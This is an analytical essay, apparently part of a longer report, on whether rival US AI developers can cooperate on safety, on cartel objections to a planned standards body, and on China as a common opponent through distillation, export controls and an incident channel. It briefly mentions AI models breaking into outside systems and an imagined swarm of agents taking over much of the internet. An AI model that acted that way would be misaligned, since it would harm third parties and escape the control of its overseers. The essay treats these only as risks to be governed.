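At present, rivals can learn very little from the signatures. A promise reassures a competitor only if a company that meant to race would hesitate to make it, and any company could sign the Accord and still race. Rivals can learn more from restraint that requires a company to give something up. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which was a bigger step than anything in the Accord.

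The board committees could be the most valuable part. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An auditor who reports to independent directors gives worried employees a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. This would help staff more than it would build trust between rival companies, but a company that acts on internal warnings is less likely to start a race to the bottom by accident.

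### Whether staff would follow

The condition that members follow their leaders seems easy to meet among safety researchers, who are more likely to leave because their leaders do too little about safety than because they do too much. The Anthropic employee mentioned above resigned in September, and The Straits Times quotes Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who warned that "we might be running out of time" to prevent a catastrophe. These cases and the July statement on pacing, which 1,200 employees signed, suggest that the companies' technical staff would accept common safety standards and that many would welcome them.

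Most of that evidence comes from people who work on AI risk. Sales teams, product managers and shareholders have had no reason to object yet, since neither the Forum nor the Accord has visibly delayed a product, and the Authority has no standards. The condition is therefore probably met for the little that the companies have agreed so far. It will be harder to meet when a standard delays a flagship model while Meta, or another developer outside the Authority, releases one.

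### Do these bodies shut out smaller companies?

In an attack on the planned Authority on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller competitor Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate", and whose interests they protect.

The worry has some basis. The Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so three companies could choose benchmarks that subject a rival's models to it. The fixed costs of testing also weigh more heavily on small companies. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open models, even if nobody had intended that. 李 reports similar fears within the industry.

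The best reply is that the standards would apply only to the most capable models. Under the present plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would bind themselves, while most of the companies that fear exclusion would have no duties in the first round. A cartel normally puts the burdens on its competitors. Gomez also has an interest in the matter, and Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

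The reply deals with the cost of the rules better than with the question of who writes them. A company with no duties today may cross the threshold in a year, after its largest competitors have already settled the rules. Exempting open models for long would also defeat the purpose of the rules, since a dangerous model that anyone can download is at least as much of a problem as one behind a company's filters.

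Giving smaller developers a say before the rules apply to them would be a partial answer. FINRA reserves seats on its board for small firms and has more governors from outside the industry than from within it. None of the people discussed for the Authority's top posts comes from a smaller AI developer. The closest is Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Mistral.

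## China as a common opponent of American developers

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, helped plan the Standards Authority or signed the White House Accord. Some of the cooperation among American developers is directed against Chinese competitors. Sherif, who had used a common enemy at his 1949 camp, warned that uniting groups against an enemy leads to a larger conflict. In AI, the best test of his warning is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

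### What the companies share about distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model by sending it a great many prompts and training on the answers, which saves some of the research and computing that went into the original. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published information about Chinese companies doing this to them (Toner, 2026). Anthropic gave the most detail, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and counting over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts. The judgement that these accounts were used for distillation was Anthropic's own.

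The companies also share information about such attempts through the Forum and have taken the matter to the American authorities (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Stopping distillation is a joint goal in Sherif's sense, more clearly than much of what the companies say about safety. When Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. The two companies' defences had moved the problem to another company. The same report suggests that exchanging warnings has not solved the problem. Martindale adds that Chinese developers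 can buy other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to block than suspicious accounts.

A common opponent can also change how rivals see an old quarrel. In August 2025 Anthropic accused OpenAI of using Claude to develop competing products, which OpenAI disputed. All three American companies have since accused Chinese firms of doing much the same with their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI now warn each other about such misuse.

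The companies publish far more about safety, including tests of each other's models, but rivals learn little from it about who is holding back. The companies find it easier to cooperate against copying than to show each other that they are being careful, because warnings about distillation protect their secrets, while proof of restraint would reveal some of them.

Cooperation against Chinese data theft might still help developers cooperate on loss of control. The Banks and Schiff bill puts information about the two in the same antitrust exemption, so a senator who cares only about China could vote for both.

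The two camps are also less separate than the accusations imply. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This breaks no contract, since the Chinese developers offer these models for others to use, but it means the rivalry is not a clean contest between two national teams.

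### China as a reason not to slow down

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has put the American case on AI to Chinese officials. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who believes that will accept almost any other risk to keep China from winning.

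President Trump has applied the argument to safety rules. When he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September on an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He conceded in the same speech that AI has "some bad elements".

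Anthropic also uses this argument, writing in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But unlike Trump, he wants to limit how fast American companies develop AI, and he promised in September that pacing would not make the United States lose its lead.

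The argument suits any company that doesn't want to slow down, but it may still be true. Whether it is depends largely on how far ahead American developers are.

### How large the lead is

The gap in computing power is wide. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for building frontier models and writes that democracies "currently hold a substantial lead" in it. It attributes the lead to American and allied innovation and to the export controls that protect that innovation. Amodei wants to keep those controls, so his company has a reason to credit them.

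The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said China had ordered few while trying to build its own chips. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November.

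The gap between the models is much smaller, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind. Distillation probably helps explain the difference. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the methods for training on American models' output were increasingly sophisticated and were used partly to make up for the shortage of chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

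The size of the American lead limits how long American developers could slow down without losing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers are six months behind. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the lead shrinks each month by the difference in speed. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying new American models, that half slows down too, and the lead shrinks more slowly.

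| American speed, as a share of today's | Months until China catches up, without copying | Months until China catches up, if half its progress is copying |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 | 48 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| None | 6 | 12 |

So even a six-month lead would allow a moderate slowdown for a year or two, but not a long pause, which is roughly Amodei's position. The right-hand column matters for the argument about speed because a company that complains of large-scale copying implies that its rival's pace depends partly on its own. The effect of copying is probably smaller than the table suggests, since Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already released.

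Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November shows how someone can argue for keeping a lead over China without considering its size. He said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He also said American developers had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Both can be true, since a weaker model can still do damage. But if a large lead in chips doesn't give American developers room for caution, it's hard to see what size of lead would.

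### A danger that both countries share

Amodei's worst case, a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet, would cross national borders. American and Chinese companies have signed commitments with such dangers in mind. China's Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but by December 2025 none of them had published the promised safety framework, and neither had five of the 17 non-Chinese signatories. In December 2024 a separate group of 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through a Chinese industry alliance on testing for dangers and being open about models' limits. MiniMax shows that a company can sign a shared safety pledge and also appear in a rival's report on distillation.

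Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for cooperation. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure it "always remains under human control", in the wording of China's state news agency (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Such appeals are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains from rules that hold back the leader. They would be more convincing if Chinese developers had published their frameworks.

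By 26 September, the US and Chinese governments had both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

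The channel serves a joint goal. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers without orders from any person, Chinese engineers would see the attack but could mistake it for an act of the American government, and only the Americans could tell them otherwise. Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Neither side has to give up much for this, and much of it is still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

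Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". This fits Sherif's finding that it took several shared tasks to stop his boys fighting. The two presidents plan to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time this year. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level talks as an attempt to make stability between the countries more durable than the leaders' personal relations (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

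### Talks and export controls together

In his third step, Amodei asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He applauds the incident channel in a footnote to his November essay. The US government takes a similar approach. It kept chip controls out of its proposal for the alert system and tightened them three days before Trump met Xi.

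There is a precedent for separating cooperation from competition. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 while Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc stayed in force. Bessent similarly says that the agreement on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

Warnings about accidents can probably continue despite the chip controls, because both sides want them whoever is ahead. An agreement to slow down would be harder to reach. The controls hold China back whether or not its developers are careful, so they offer China nothing in return for restraint, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown would keep China in second place. Martindale reports that China has already warned of "countermeasures" if America tries to constrain its AI models. Amodei writes that any agreement must take seriously how hard it is to verify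 compliance. If the American government can't check Chinese training runs, it may see chip controls as the one limit that doesn't depend on trust.

### Whether unity against China helps or prevents restraint

Those who think a common opponent helps can point to the table above. A longer lead gives American companies more time for safety work, and restricting distillation and chip exports lengthens the lead without anyone building faster. Anthropic's paper describes the task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage", which supports denying China chips and data more than it supports building faster. Opposing China together also gives rival companies a reason to meet that politicians in both parties accept.

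Critics think the framing of China as a common opponent itself causes harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a story, common among American policymakers and think tanks, in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins for good. If that story is right, no lead is large enough to make slowing down safe. The Decoder reads an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing", in which cooperation mainly means an alliance of democracies closed to other countries.

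The evidence from 2026 supports the critics on how officials use the argument, because Trump and Bessent have cited China to oppose guardrails, not to argue for using the lead for safety. The evidence on companies is less clear. The Forum's members have shared warnings about Chinese copying without any visible slowdown, but Amodei, who stresses the Chinese threat as much as anyone in the industry, is also the one asking for speed limits.

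The dispute over AI, which corresponds to Sherif's larger conflict, grew during the year, with new accusations, tighter chip rules and threats of retaliation. The companies' cooperation can't be the main cause, since American chip controls date from 2022, before the Forum existed. But the companies have given the government further reasons for such measures by bringing it their complaints.

If Congress passed speed limits, it would probably face pressure to lift them whenever a Chinese developer came close to catching up. The law would then contain a competitor clause for a whole country. American officials would have to judge how capable and careful Chinese developers were, with even less access to them than OpenAI has to Anthropic.
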